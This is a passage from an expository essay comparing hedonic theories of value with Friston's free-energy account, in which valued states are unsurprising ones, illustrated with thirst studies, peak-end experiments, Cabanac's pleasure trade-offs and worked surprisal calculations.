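# Value as Expectation or as Pleasure: Whether Valued States Are Unsurprising States

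## Two accounts of what makes a state valuable

People and other animals seek some states and avoid others, and philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about why. According to the hedonic account, a family of theories going back at least to Epicurus, creatures value a state because it feels good or seems likely to. The expectation account grew out of the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. According to this account, the states a creature values are the states it expects, in a technical sense of "expects".

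A thirsty person pours a glass of water and drinks it. On the hedonic account, the person drinks for pleasure and relief, because thirst is unpleasant and cool water is pleasant. On the expectation account, the person's brain and body embody a probabilistic model in which being hydrated is very likely and being dehydrated is very unlikely. A dry mouth is unlikely under this model, and drinking returns the person to a likely state. Drinking may also be pleasant, but this account doesn't use the pleasure to explain why the person drinks.

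Both accounts fit the everyday facts, and the physiology of thirst doesn't easily settle which is right. Drinking quenches thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens using sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water never rehydrates it. Activity in the brain's thirst-promoting neurons still fell in proportion to the amount the animal drank, and it stayed low for tens of minutes. Water passing through the mouth produced this effect, while licking or swallowing alone did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that quick relief from thirst is a learned prediction of the body's future state. This seems to favor the expectation account, but a defender of the hedonic account can reply that the relief is immediate and that the animal drinks to get it, whatever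 mechanism produces it.

### The two theses

On the hedonic account, a state's value, or its power to motivate, comes from the pleasure it gives or promises, including relief from something unpleasant. The claims about value and motivation are separate, because a person could believe that pleasure makes states valuable without believing that it drives anyone to pursue them.

On the expectation account, valued states are those to which a creature's own model gives high probability, so the creature acts to bring them about. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, define the value of an observed state s as the natural logarithm of the probability that the creature's model, m, gives it: V(s) = ln P(s | m). *Hierarchical Active Inference* makes the same identification for incentive value, its term for an outcome's power to attract, and attributes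 the probabilities to "subpersonal" prior beliefs. A thirsty person therefore need not have any opinion about hydration, since the model may be just the way the nervous system regulates the body.

The two accounts can agree completely about which states a creature will pursue and still differ about why. Most people would say that a mouse goes after cheese because cheese is rewarding. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, reverse this explanation. They argue that cheese counts as rewarding because the mouse's model gives a high probability to encountering it, and the mouse acts accordingly. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, go further and ask whether the notion of reward is needed at all to explain adaptive behaviour.

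In this literature, reward means an outcome or signal that reinforces behaviour. The definition doesn't require it to be pleasant or conscious. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, object that this definition makes explanations by reward circular. Someone goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that they go to the café. The objection is fair when reward is defined only by its effect on behaviour, but the hedonic account can avoid it if there is an independent check on pleasure, such as asking the customer whether they enjoyed the coffee.

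### Putting numbers on expectation

The probabilities come from a generative model, which is a creature's probabilistic model of how the states of the world and its own actions produce what it senses. In the simplest case, as Sajid and colleagues define it, the model specifies how probable each hidden state is and how probable each observation is given that state. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to the body being short of water and 0.9 to it having enough, and gives a dry mouth a probability of 0.8 when water is short and 0.05 when it isn't. The total probability of a dry mouth is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

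Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to an outcome, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An outcome of probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.11 nats, one of probability 0.1 has about 2.30, and one of probability 0.01 has about 4.61. The dry mouth has a surprisal of about 2.08 nats. A certain outcome has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

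Value in the equation above is therefore negative surprisal, and its maximum is zero. Only differences in value matter, since, as Sajid and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every log preference changes nothing. An outcome of probability 0.9 has a value about 2.20 nats higher than one of probability 0.1, whatever constant is added.

Surprisal is a number, and it can be high even when nobody feels surprised. *Novelty or Surprise?* mentions the usual illustration, a television screen full of static. Any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable and so has very high surprisal, but nobody who watches static stays surprised for long. Similarly, a traveller who has gone three days in the desert without water isn't surprised to be thirsty, but the thirst can still have high surprisal under the model that regulates the traveller's body.

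The entropy of a probability distribution is the average surprisal of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a creature is hydrated with probability 0.9 and dehydrated with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33 nats. If the two conditions are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69 nats. Friston's case for the expectation account starts from the premise that living things stay alive by keeping to a small range of bodily states, and so keep the entropy of those states low.

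### Three questions about value

People who argue about value often have different questions in mind. They may be asking about motive (what moves a creature to act), pleasure (what feeling good consists in) or welfare (what is good for the creature). These questions are easy to confuse in the case of thirst, because an ordinary thirsty person wants water, enjoys drinking it and is better off afterwards.

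Less ordinary cases of drinking show that wanting something, enjoying it and benefiting from it can occur separately. Some psychiatric patients drink water far beyond any bodily need and at risk to their lives. According to *The Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis, Homeostatic Satiety, and Compulsions*, some of them report excessive thirst, but more report that they drink to feel better, to cleanse themselves, or to appease an obsession or delusion. These people are strongly drawn to water, some of them perhaps by the promise of feeling better, but the water is bad for them. An unconscious patient on a saline drip benefits from the fluid while neither wanting nor enjoying it. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point to studies of addiction in which people expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. The neuroscientist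 Kent Berridge uses the terms "wanting" and "liking" for this distinction between motivation and pleasure.

Someone could therefore accept the expectation account of motive and reject it for the other two questions. Such a person would say that people drink because their bodies' models give high probability to being hydrated, but that the pleasantness of a cold drink is a felt quality which no probability captures. They would also say that water is good for people because it keeps them healthy or lets them enjoy their lives, whatever any model makes probable. These views are consistent, because the fact that a creature acts to bring about the states its model makes probable doesn't show, without further premises, that those states feel good or benefit the creature.

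The missing premise for pleasure is a theory of valence, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* offers one that defines valence mathematically in terms of free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprisal and that a brain could compute. This theory could be false even if the expectation account is right about why people drink.

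For welfare, the missing premise is that the states a creature's model makes probable are the ones that benefit it. This is easy to believe about body temperature. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, say that human core temperature has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and they treat staying in that range as one of the body's most basic expectations. But they treat habits and skills the same way, including the morning coffee and whatever else belongs to a person's way of life. For some people that includes a daily packet of cigarettes, and it is hard to see how expecting the cigarettes could make them good for the smoker.

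Kiverstein and colleagues also use "valence" more broadly, for a creature's sensitivity to what is good or bad for its own self-maintenance. This broader use ties feeling to welfare by definition, but whether the two go together is one of the points in dispute. Antifreeze, for example, can kill, but its sweet taste has positive valence in the narrow sense.

The hedonic account divides along the same lines. Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasure and pain determine both what people do and what they ought to do. A modern hedonist could keep pleasure as the thing that makes a life go well and accept Friston's explanation of behaviour. But ordinary evidence also supports the hedonic account of motive. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* reports that, in humans, a pleasant flavour or an aversive taste can override the body's control of its fluid balance. An expectation theorist can reply that the model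 assigns high probability to pleasant flavours as well as to hydration. The same reply could be made about any drink people like, so it carries little weight without independent evidence of what the model contains.

### Two senses of "expected"

The word "expect" can express a prediction or a standard. Someone who expects rain is making a prediction, and a dry afternoon proves it wrong. But when a host expects guests to wipe their feet, that is a standard, which still applies if they leave muddy footprints. Much of the dispute over the expectation account depends on a technical version of this ambiguity.

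A forecast is the probability a creature assigns to what will happen, learned from evidence. A prior preference is a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a target for action, regardless of the forecast. Active inference, the theory of perception and action built on the free energy principle, uses both. Because both are probability distributions, theorists tend to describe them in terms of belief and expectation. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes goals as the outcomes that we "realistically expect (hope)" to reach.

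In active inference, the distribution that defines value is the prior preference, not a forecast of what will happen. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, asks why utility should correspond to probability. A person born into poverty may be very likely to go without basic goods, but that does not make going without them valuable. The expectation account would therefore be false if "expected" meant "forecast", but the person's accurate forecast does not change the prior preference. Gershman explains that the theory assumes evolution has equipped creatures to treat bad states as improbable, since ancestors who spent much time in such states left fewer offspring.

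A hungry animal shows the difference in numbers. On the expectation account, as Yon and colleagues summarise it, a hungry rat in a laboratory predicts that it will soon be fed, and so predicts its own press of the food lever, and the press follows from the prediction. Now put the rat somewhere with hardly any food. Experience has taught it that if it stays in its nest it has a 1 per cent chance of ending the day fed, and that if it goes out to search the chance is 20 per cent. Its forecast is hunger either way. Its prior preference gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, which makes the surprisal of those outcomes 0.11 and 2.30 nats. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the theory's own.)

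| | Stay in the nest | Go out and search |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of being fed | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average surprisal, judged by the forecast | 0.06 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Average surprisal, judged by the prior preference | 2.28 nats | 1.86 nats |

The bottom row weights each outcome's surprisal under the prior preference by its forecast probability. For searching, that is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 2.30. Searching is the less surprising course by this measure, so the rat goes out even though it forecasts that it will probably come home hungry. If "expected" referred only to the forecast, the rat should stay where it is, because hunger there is nearly certain and therefore unsurprising. Active inference combines the forecast and the prior preference in a score called expected free energy, which also accounts for how much uncertainty a course of action would leave. In the version that Parr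 and Pezzulo use, one term measures how far the predicted outcomes of a course of action are from a separate distribution of preferred outcomes.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe a still simpler creature that prefers to see red but finds only blue when it explores its world. It learns to predict blue everywhere, but its preference for red doesn't change, because the model stores preferences separately from what it learns about the environment.

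Some versions of the theory use a single prediction as both a forecast and a target, which raises the question of why a starving creature doesn't simply stop predicting that it will eat. Kiverstein and colleagues take this worry from the philosopher Colin Klein, and the usual answer appeals to precision. Precision is the confidence, or inverse variance, given to a prediction or a signal, and it determines how much weight each gets when they conflict. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C with a precision of 9, and the senses report 35 °C with a precision of 1. The weighted average is 36.8 °C, so the prediction barely changes, and the mismatch with the senses remains until action, such as shivering or finding a coat, removes it. The drawback, as Yon and colleagues observe, is that giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence. A prediction held firmly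 enough to serve as a target is therefore a poor forecast for as long as it serves as one.

The drinking experiments involve the other kind of prediction. When the animals drank repeatedly without rehydrating, water in the mouth quieted their thirst neurons less and less, and Liu and colleagues found in tests with concentrated salt water that the learning works in both directions. Because this prediction changes with evidence, it is a forecast of what water in the mouth will soon do for the body. It doesn't explain why the animal should seek a hydrated body over a dry one. To explain that, the expectation account needs a prior preference, and the hedonic account needs the pleasure of drinking or the misery of thirst.

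## Pleasure as the source of value and motive

Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by calling pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" that determine both what people will do and what they ought to do. The first claim, a theory of motive, is called psychological or motivational hedonism, and the second, a theory of what is worth having, is called ethical hedonism.

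As a claim about what people will do, Bentham's is stronger than a hedonist needs. People sometimes fail to act on their motives through weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, and they often misjudge what will please them. A more modest version is that only pleasure and pain motivate anyone. (There is a weaker version still, that pleasure has some influence on behaviour, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as true and not especially useful.)

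People want many things besides pleasure, such as money, clean windows and news of their friends. Psychological hedonists account for these by distinguishing basic desires from non-basic ones. A desire is basic if a person has it independently of any beliefs about what its object will bring about. Someone who wants to see the dentist only because it will stop a toothache has a non-basic desire. Hedonists claim that every basic desire is for one's own pleasure or the avoidance of one's own pain, and that people want everything else because they think it will lead to one of these.

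In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that people desire a thing in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. An idea can be pleasant now even if its object will give no pleasure later. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, describes "reinforcement hedonism", the view that people can want anything for its own sake, but that their desires gain strength only through association with pleasure and pain. A child who enjoys her parents' praise for sharing may come to want other children to have toys for those children's sake, rather than for her own pleasure.

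### Four kinds of utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, hedonism was prominent in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century psychology and economics as well as philosophy. Economists adopted Bentham's word "utility" for pleasure and pain. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would continuously plot the intensity of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness between two dates. Later economists redefined "utility" as the weight an outcome carries in a decision. They dropped pleasure because they thought that nobody could measure it and that rational people's choices would reveal it anyway. Economists infer this weight from people's choices and then use it to explain those choices. Critics find the same circularity in explanations of behaviour by reward.

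Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, tried to avoid the circularity by measuring pleasure separately from choice. Their opening example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as willing to use that toaster as the other. His case shows that four meanings of "utility" can differ.

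| | What it is | The left-hand toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility | What a person believes an outcome will feel like | He foresees no shock |
| Decision utility | The weight the outcome carries in the person's choice | The same as for the other toaster |
| Experienced utility | How pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while it lasts | Painful |
| Remembered utility | How the person later rates the whole episode | He has no bad memory of it |

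People with sound memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but went on for another 30 seconds, while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15 °C. When the subjects had to choose one of the trials to repeat, 69 per cent chose the long one, even though it added half a minute of milder pain. Nobody described the extra half-minute as pleasurable.

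Kahneman and his co-authors explain the choice by what they call Peak-End evaluation. The remembered utility of an episode is close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and its duration has little effect. For the 21 people whose pain fell noticeably as the water warmed, the average pain rating on a scale from 0 to 14 was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. If their pain peaked at 60 seconds, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4) / 2, or 6.45, so the long trial should leave the milder memory. Edgeworth's method of adding up the moments gives the opposite ranking. If the pain fell steadily, the last half-minute adds 30 × 6.45, or about 194 units of pain, to the first minute's total. Seventeen of these 21 people chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 whose pain did not fall much.

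A study of colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital found the same pattern. Patients' ratings of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak and final pain, but at only 0.03 with how long the procedure lasted. Predicted utility was also inaccurate in two other experiments, where people could not foresee how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition.

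All of this is compatible with psychological hedonism. The people with their hands in the water chose the trial they remembered disliking less, so they were trying to avoid pain and were mistaken about how to do it. But a hedonist has to give up the economists' assumption that choices reveal what gives people most pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues decline to endorse Bentham's claim that pain and pleasure are our "sovereign masters". They recommend experienced utility only for cases where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are what matters.

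### What pleasure is

The most natural theory of pleasure is that pleasant experiences share a felt quality, which is what makes them pleasant. This shared quality is hard to find. Fred Feldman describes a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two sensations that seem to feel completely different. Defenders of the theory reply that each sensation comes with a further feeling, pleasantness, which is the same in both. They may be right, but other people have looked for this feeling in their own experience and reported that it isn't there.

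Feldman concludes that pleasures have in common the attitude people take to them. A sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it is pleased to be having it, and he thinks being pleased can't be analysed further. Chris Heathwood analyses it as desire, so that a pleasant sensation is one that a person has, believes they are having and wants to be having. This easily accounts for the man on the beach, who can want two very different sensations. As a theory of motive, though, it is circular again. If a pleasant drink is just a drink that the drinker wants to be having, saying that people want the drink because it is pleasant explains very little.

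In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects instead that it's unclear what it could mean to desire something one already knows one has. The desire can't be for the pleasure to continue either, because someone who has just finished a tedious job takes pleasure in finishing it but doesn't want to go on with it or start another.

Carruthers's own theory is that pleasure represents value. His example in *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024) is the taste of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure represents the taste as good to some degree, much as perception represents a thing as large or bright, and so makes continuing to eat seem worthwhile. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, compares this with the rough sense of number that lets people and many other animals tell, without counting, that one group is larger than another. The value is biological, in that pleasure represents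 its object as good for the creature's inclusive fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives who share them. The creature needs no concept of fitness. Pleasure represents fitness because it carries information about fitness and acquired its role in decisions by carrying that information. On this theory, pleasure can misrepresent value, as it presumably does when a creature enjoys the sweetness of antifreeze.

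Other philosophers agree that pleasure has content but disagree about what it is. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward think it is a command, "more of this!", where "this" is the experience itself, and that displeasure is a command for less of it. Carruthers replies that people can't help staring at a gruesome accident, although a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. This objection isn't decisive, since curiosity could outweigh the command. Timothy Schroeder thinks pleasure is a way of sensing a net increase in how far one's desires are fulfilled. A reviewer of his *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this identification arbitrary.

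These theories differ on whether pleasure must be conscious. If pleasure is a felt quality, it has to be felt, although some defenders of this theory think that people can fail to notice it. Their example is someone who has grown used to a whining refrigerator and realises how unpleasant the noise was only when it stops. If pleasure is an attitude, it need not feel like anything. Feldman accepts this about being pleased, but he denies that anyone can have an experience without being aware of it. If pleasure is a representation of value, it can be conscious or unconscious. When a person eats sugar or fat, the gut sends reward signals to structures deep in the brain, and Carruthers counts these signals as unconscious pleasures.

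*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes experiments that seem to support unconscious pleasure. Thirsty people who were shown happy faces too briefly to notice them then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than people shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. None of the faces changed people's reported moods. In another study, cocaine users worked for infusions too weak to give them any feeling of pleasure or arousal. Someone who thinks pleasure is a felt quality can accept these results but deny that they concern pleasure. The experimenters measured how strongly the drink or the drug attracted people, and Berridge himself holds that "wanting" can occur without "liking".

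### Pleasure as a common currency

People and other animals constantly choose between things as different as warmth and rest, or honey and freedom from bee stings, so something in the brain must rank the options on a single scale. The ethologists McFarland and Sibly argued for such a scale in 1975, and the physiologist Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, proposed that the scale is pleasure. A creature, he proposed, adds up the pleasure and displeasure that each option brings and takes the option with the highest total. This is the most persuasive argument for the hedonic account of motive, partly because Cabanac tested it.

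Cabanac started with single sensations. Moderate heat on the skin is pleasant to someone whose body is too cold and unpleasant to someone whose body is too hot, and cold has the reverse effect. A flavour that pleases a hungry person leaves a full one indifferent or disgusted. Cabanac called this dependence of pleasure on the body's internal state alliesthesia. A chilled person can therefore correct their core temperature without knowing what it is. They can move towards whatever feels good, and the pleasure fades as the body returns to normal. When experimenters asked people to find their most pleasant skin temperature, the equations that described their choices were practically the same as the equations for shivering and sweating.

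Cabanac then tested how people weigh one sensation against another. In one study, twelve people played a video game for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In a separate session, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found a chamber that cooled from 25 to 7 °C over an hour. They also played the game in the cooling chamber and could leave whenever they wanted. If people add up pleasure and displeasure, each should have left when the displeasure they had reported from the cold equalled the enjoyment they had reported from the game.

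Predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.98, and the actual time in minutes was roughly 0.993 times the predicted time, plus 5.29. Someone whose ratings cancelled out at 30 minutes would be expected to leave at about 35. Cabanac suggests that the extra minutes were the time the cold took to become clearly more unpleasant than the game was pleasant. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people would leave.

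Rats make similar trades. They ran 16 metres through a maze at −15 °C to eat tastier food, even though ordinary food was freely available in a warm shelter, and they made fewer trips when the food in the maze was less tasty. But rats don't rate their pleasure, so here Cabanac infers it from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The human result is harder to dismiss because the ratings and the choices came from different sessions, but it doesn't prove that pleasure caused the choices. Some other process could rank the options and produce both the ratings and the choices. Asking people about pleasure every five minutes may also make them think about it more. In related experiments, people tolerated cold or aching thighs for money, but Cabanac measured only the discomfort and assumed that the pleasure of the money balanced it. The need for a common scale doesn't by itself favour pleasure either,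 because surprisal under a prior preference also puts food, warmth and rest on one scale, measured in nats.

### Desires for something other than pleasure

Carruthers accepts the common currency, though he prefers to call it a common scale because largely separate brain networks process pleasure and displeasure. He denies that psychological hedonism follows from it. The dispute goes back to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop. In a sermon (reproduced by Project Canterbury), Butler argues that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because of a "prior suitableness between the object and the passion". They have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concludes that hunger is a desire for food, not for the pleasure of eating, since that pleasure depends on already having the appetite. David Hume made the same point about fame, power, vengeance and the happiness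 of other people.

A hedonist can answer that the desire for food is non-basic, and that people want food because they expect to enjoy it. Butler would then ask where the enjoyment came from. Alliesthesia suggests a reply. Warmth is pleasant to a chilled person because the body is cold, whether or not the person wanted warmth. A bodily need can therefore supply the suitableness that Butler noticed without being a desire. A person enjoys a first warm bath because the body needs heat, and wants a second because they remember the first. This explanation works well for food and warmth, but it's much less convincing for revenge, which meets no bodily need and seems to please only those who already want it. Reinforcement hedonists don't disagree with Butler, because they also think people want things other than pleasure.

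Hedonists have more trouble explaining desires for things that a person will never experience. A soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades won't be there to enjoy their survival. Perhaps she expects a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pleasure in her own heroism. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, a hedonist can tell such a story about any action. If someone goes to wrestling practice expecting it to hurt their knees, the hedonist can say they find a hidden pleasure in wrestling. If the same person stays home to eat linguine, the hedonist can say they did it for the pleasure of the linguine. The theory doesn't predict which they will choose, because it fits both choices equally well. Cabanac avoided this problem by using pleasure ratings from separate sessions, but no such ratings exist for the soldier.

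Mill's formula gives the hedonist another reply. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her granddaughter in her will. She will never see her granddaughter own it, but the thought pleases her now, and this pleasure could move her to sign. It doesn't follow that she signs in order to be pleased. If a lawyer offered to draw up a worthless will and make her forget it was worthless, she would presumably refuse, even though she could have the same pleasant thought.

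Carruthers builds a theory of desire on this kind of case. According to *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire* (2025), felt desires always contain anticipatory pleasure. When someone imagines an outcome, the brain's valuation networks respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the thought. Because he takes pleasure to represent value, he concludes that a person who saves a life does it because saving the life seems good, not to feel good afterwards. He thinks that other theories of pleasure do lead to psychological hedonism. These include the theory, discussed in *Human Motives* (2023), that pleasure is an intrinsically good property of experience, and the command theory, on which people act to get more of an experience.

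That doesn't seem to follow if pleasure is a felt quality. The grandmother's pleasure could be a felt quality that is good in itself, and it could cause her to sign even if she isn't signing to get it. So whatever pleasure turns out to be, hedonists can still claim that pleasure at a thought causes people to act, as long as they give up the claim that people always aim at pleasure. Carruthers's theory also reverses the hedonic account of value. On his theory, her granddaughter's owning the house pleases the grandmother because it seems good to her, whereas a hedonist about value would say that it is good because of the pleasure.

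### Why these states feel good

A hedonist who explains behaviour by pleasure still has to explain why strawberries and warm baths please people and stones don't. The felt-quality theory identifies what pleasant experiences have in common but doesn't predict which experiences will be pleasant. Under Heathwood's theory, the question becomes why people want the sensations they do.

Most answers appeal to evolution. Carruthers distinguishes primary reinforcers, whose value natural selection has fixed, from secondary reinforcers, which gain their value through learning. Primary reinforcers include eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty, orgasm and, in humans, signs that other people like or admire them. Learning can change preferences quickly. In Carruthers's example, someone eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. Learning can also overcome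 an initial dislike, as when people come to like coffee or chili peppers.

The evolutionary story explains fairly well which states please a creature, but less well why those states feel like anything. If gut signals can guide eating without being felt, natural selection could perhaps have produced creatures that sought food and warmth without feeling pleasure. The expectation theorist also uses the evolutionary story to explain where prior preferences come from, so both sides can explain why a cold animal seeks warmth. To show that pleasure moves the animal, a hedonist would have to find something pleasure does that a prior preference for warmth would not do alone.

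## The argument that value is low surprisal

An expectation theorist could simply assume that animals have prior preferences for food, water and warmth. Friston tries to do better. He starts from the fact that living things survive for a while, and tries to derive his equation for value from it. The argument has five steps:

1. A creature that persists spends nearly all its time in a small set of the states it could be in.
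2. Its long-run distribution over states therefore has low entropy.
3. Entropy equals surprisal averaged over time.
4. So the creature behaves as if it were minimising surprisal.
5. The states it keeps returning to are the ones we call valuable, so the value of a state is V(s) = ln P(s | m).

Only the fifth step mentions value, and it gets the least argument. The other four concern how often a creature is in each state. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability of the data under that model, so Friston describes value as log evidence. On this view, a thirsty person who drinks gathers evidence for a model in which people like them are hydrated.

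### From survival to low surprisal

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, illustrate the first step with a rabbit, which spends its life repeatedly eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating. They also use human core temperature, since a reading of 29 or 41 °C means the person is in danger. Friston and Ao define a creature by the set of states it occupies. If it leaves that set, it has become something else, usually because it has died.

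A creature that keeps to fewer states has lower entropy. If it divides its time equally among n states, its entropy is ln n, which is 2.08 nats for 8 states and 6.91 nats for 1,000.

For the third step, suppose that a rabbit sleeps for 12 hours a day, eats for 6 and shelters for 6. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39 nats. Weighting each surprisal by its probability gives an entropy of 1.04 nats. Averaging the surprisal over the 24 hours of the day also gives 1.04 nats.

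The fourth step adds random disturbances such as cold winds and missed meals. If nothing opposed them, they would scatter a creature across more and more states, and its entropy would rise. Friston and Ao derive an equation for the motion of a system whose distribution over states stays the same despite such disturbances. One part of the motion climbs towards states with higher ln P, and the other circulates among states with equal ln P. If the state is a single quantity, such as body temperature, it can't circulate, so only the climb remains. Its speed is the slope of ln P multiplied by the strength of the disturbances.

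Suppose that a person's temperature is normally distributed around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. At 38.5 °C, ln P is 4.5 nats below its peak, and it rises at a rate of 6 nats per degree of cooling. If the disturbances have a strength of 0.1 (in squared degrees per hour), the body cools at 0.6 °C per hour. These figures are invented. "Minimising surprisal" here means that the body tends to move from improbable temperatures to probable ones.

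A marble in a gently shaken bowl does much the same. It stays in a few places near the bottom and rolls back when a shake sends it up the side. Nobody thinks the marble values the bottom of the bowl, so the mathematics of the first four steps alone can't show that anything has value for anyone.

### Free energy as a substitute for surprisal

A creature has no direct way to find the surprisal of what it senses. It would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden state that could have produced the sensation, which is easy when there are two such states and hopeless when there are millions. Friston therefore proposes that brains minimise variational free energy, a quantity that the physicist Richard Feynman introduced for problems of this kind. To compute it, a brain needs only its generative model and a provisional guess, Q, about the hidden states. If s is what the creature senses and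 x is a hidden state, the free energy is

F = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(s, x)] = −ln P(s) + D[Q(x) ‖ P(x | s)].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities of the hidden states given the sensation. It is zero when the guess is exactly right and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, meaning it can't be lower than surprisal.

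In the first section's example, a dry mouth had a probability of 0.125 and a surprisal of 2.08 nats. Its joint probability was 0.08 with the body short of water and 0.045 with the body having enough. If the brain guesses that the two conditions are equally likely, its free energy is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.08) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.045), or 2.12 nats.

| Guessed probability that the body is short of water | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
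|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.72 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 0.50 | 2.12 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 0.64 | 2.08 nats | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.26 nats | 0.18 nats |

The correct probability is 0.08 / 0.125, or 0.64. At that guess, free energy equals surprisal, which is 2.08 nats, and better perception can't lower it further. To lower it, the creature has to change what it senses, for instance by drinking. A moist mouth has a probability of 0.875 under this model and a surprisal of only 0.13 nats. In active inference, then, perception and action both reduce free energy, perception by improving the guess and action by changing the sensation.

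### The charge that reward explains nothing

Friston also argues against reinforcement learning and optimal control theory, which explain behaviour as the pursuit of reward or the avoidance of cost. Friston, Adams and Montague extend the charge of circularity in the coffee example to value itself. Optimal behaviour is supposed to maximise value, but value seems to be whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They doubt that anyone could write down a reward function that explains why people are reading their paper. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* (Friston, Shiner and colleagues, 2012) concludes that "rewards are just familiar sensory states".

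But priors raise the same question. Suppose someone says that a rabbit returns to its burrow because its model assigns a high probability to being there. If the only evidence for this prior is that the rabbit keeps returning, the explanation is as empty as the one it replaced. Friston, Shiner and colleagues themselves point out that suitable priors can reproduce the effect of any cost function, so a theorist who is free to choose the priors can fit any behaviour.

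Friston, Adams and Montague answer that priors have their own origin, since learning shapes the model used in perception, development builds the brain that learns, and natural selection favours some kinds of brain over others. They compare natural selection to a statistician who tries many models and keeps those with the most evidence. This does give the rabbit's priors a source other than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

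Rewards can also come from evolution, though. Friston and Ao themselves suppose that animals inherit a cost function under which states such as thirst are costly. If an appeal to evolution saves the expectation theory from circularity, it saves the reward theory too.

Friston, Adams and Montague also answer that creatures expect their future states to reduce their uncertainty. They tested this in a simulation of eye movements. The simulated viewer looked at an upright face and had three hypotheses, that the face was upright, inverted or rotated. It looked wherever it expected to learn most. Most of its eight glances went to the eyes and nose, but one went to the forehead, where the nose would have been if the face had been inverted. The program didn't need to be told that looking at noses was rewarding. This is a good explanation of looking, but it doesn't explain drinking, since a person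 can be just as certain of being dehydrated as of being hydrated.

Independent evidence is a better way to avoid the circularity. A researcher could estimate an animal's priors in one situation and use them to predict what it does in another. Reward theorists can do the same with rewards, as Cabanac did with pleasure.

### Movements that go round in circles

A person pacing round a square room walks from corner A to B to C to D and back to A. A value function gives each corner a number. If the walker moves towards higher numbers, B must be more valuable than A, C than B, D than C, and A than D, which is impossible.

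This is a simple case of a general objection that Friston and Ao make. Mathematicians can split any smooth motion into a part that goes uphill on some landscape and a part that circulates, and a value function over states specifies only the uphill part. Friston, Adams and Montague say that nearly every real movement has a circulating part, and give walking, reading and writing as examples. Prior beliefs about transitions can specify such movements. For example, a model could assign a high probability to a walker at A moving next to B, a walker at B moving next to C, and so on round the room.

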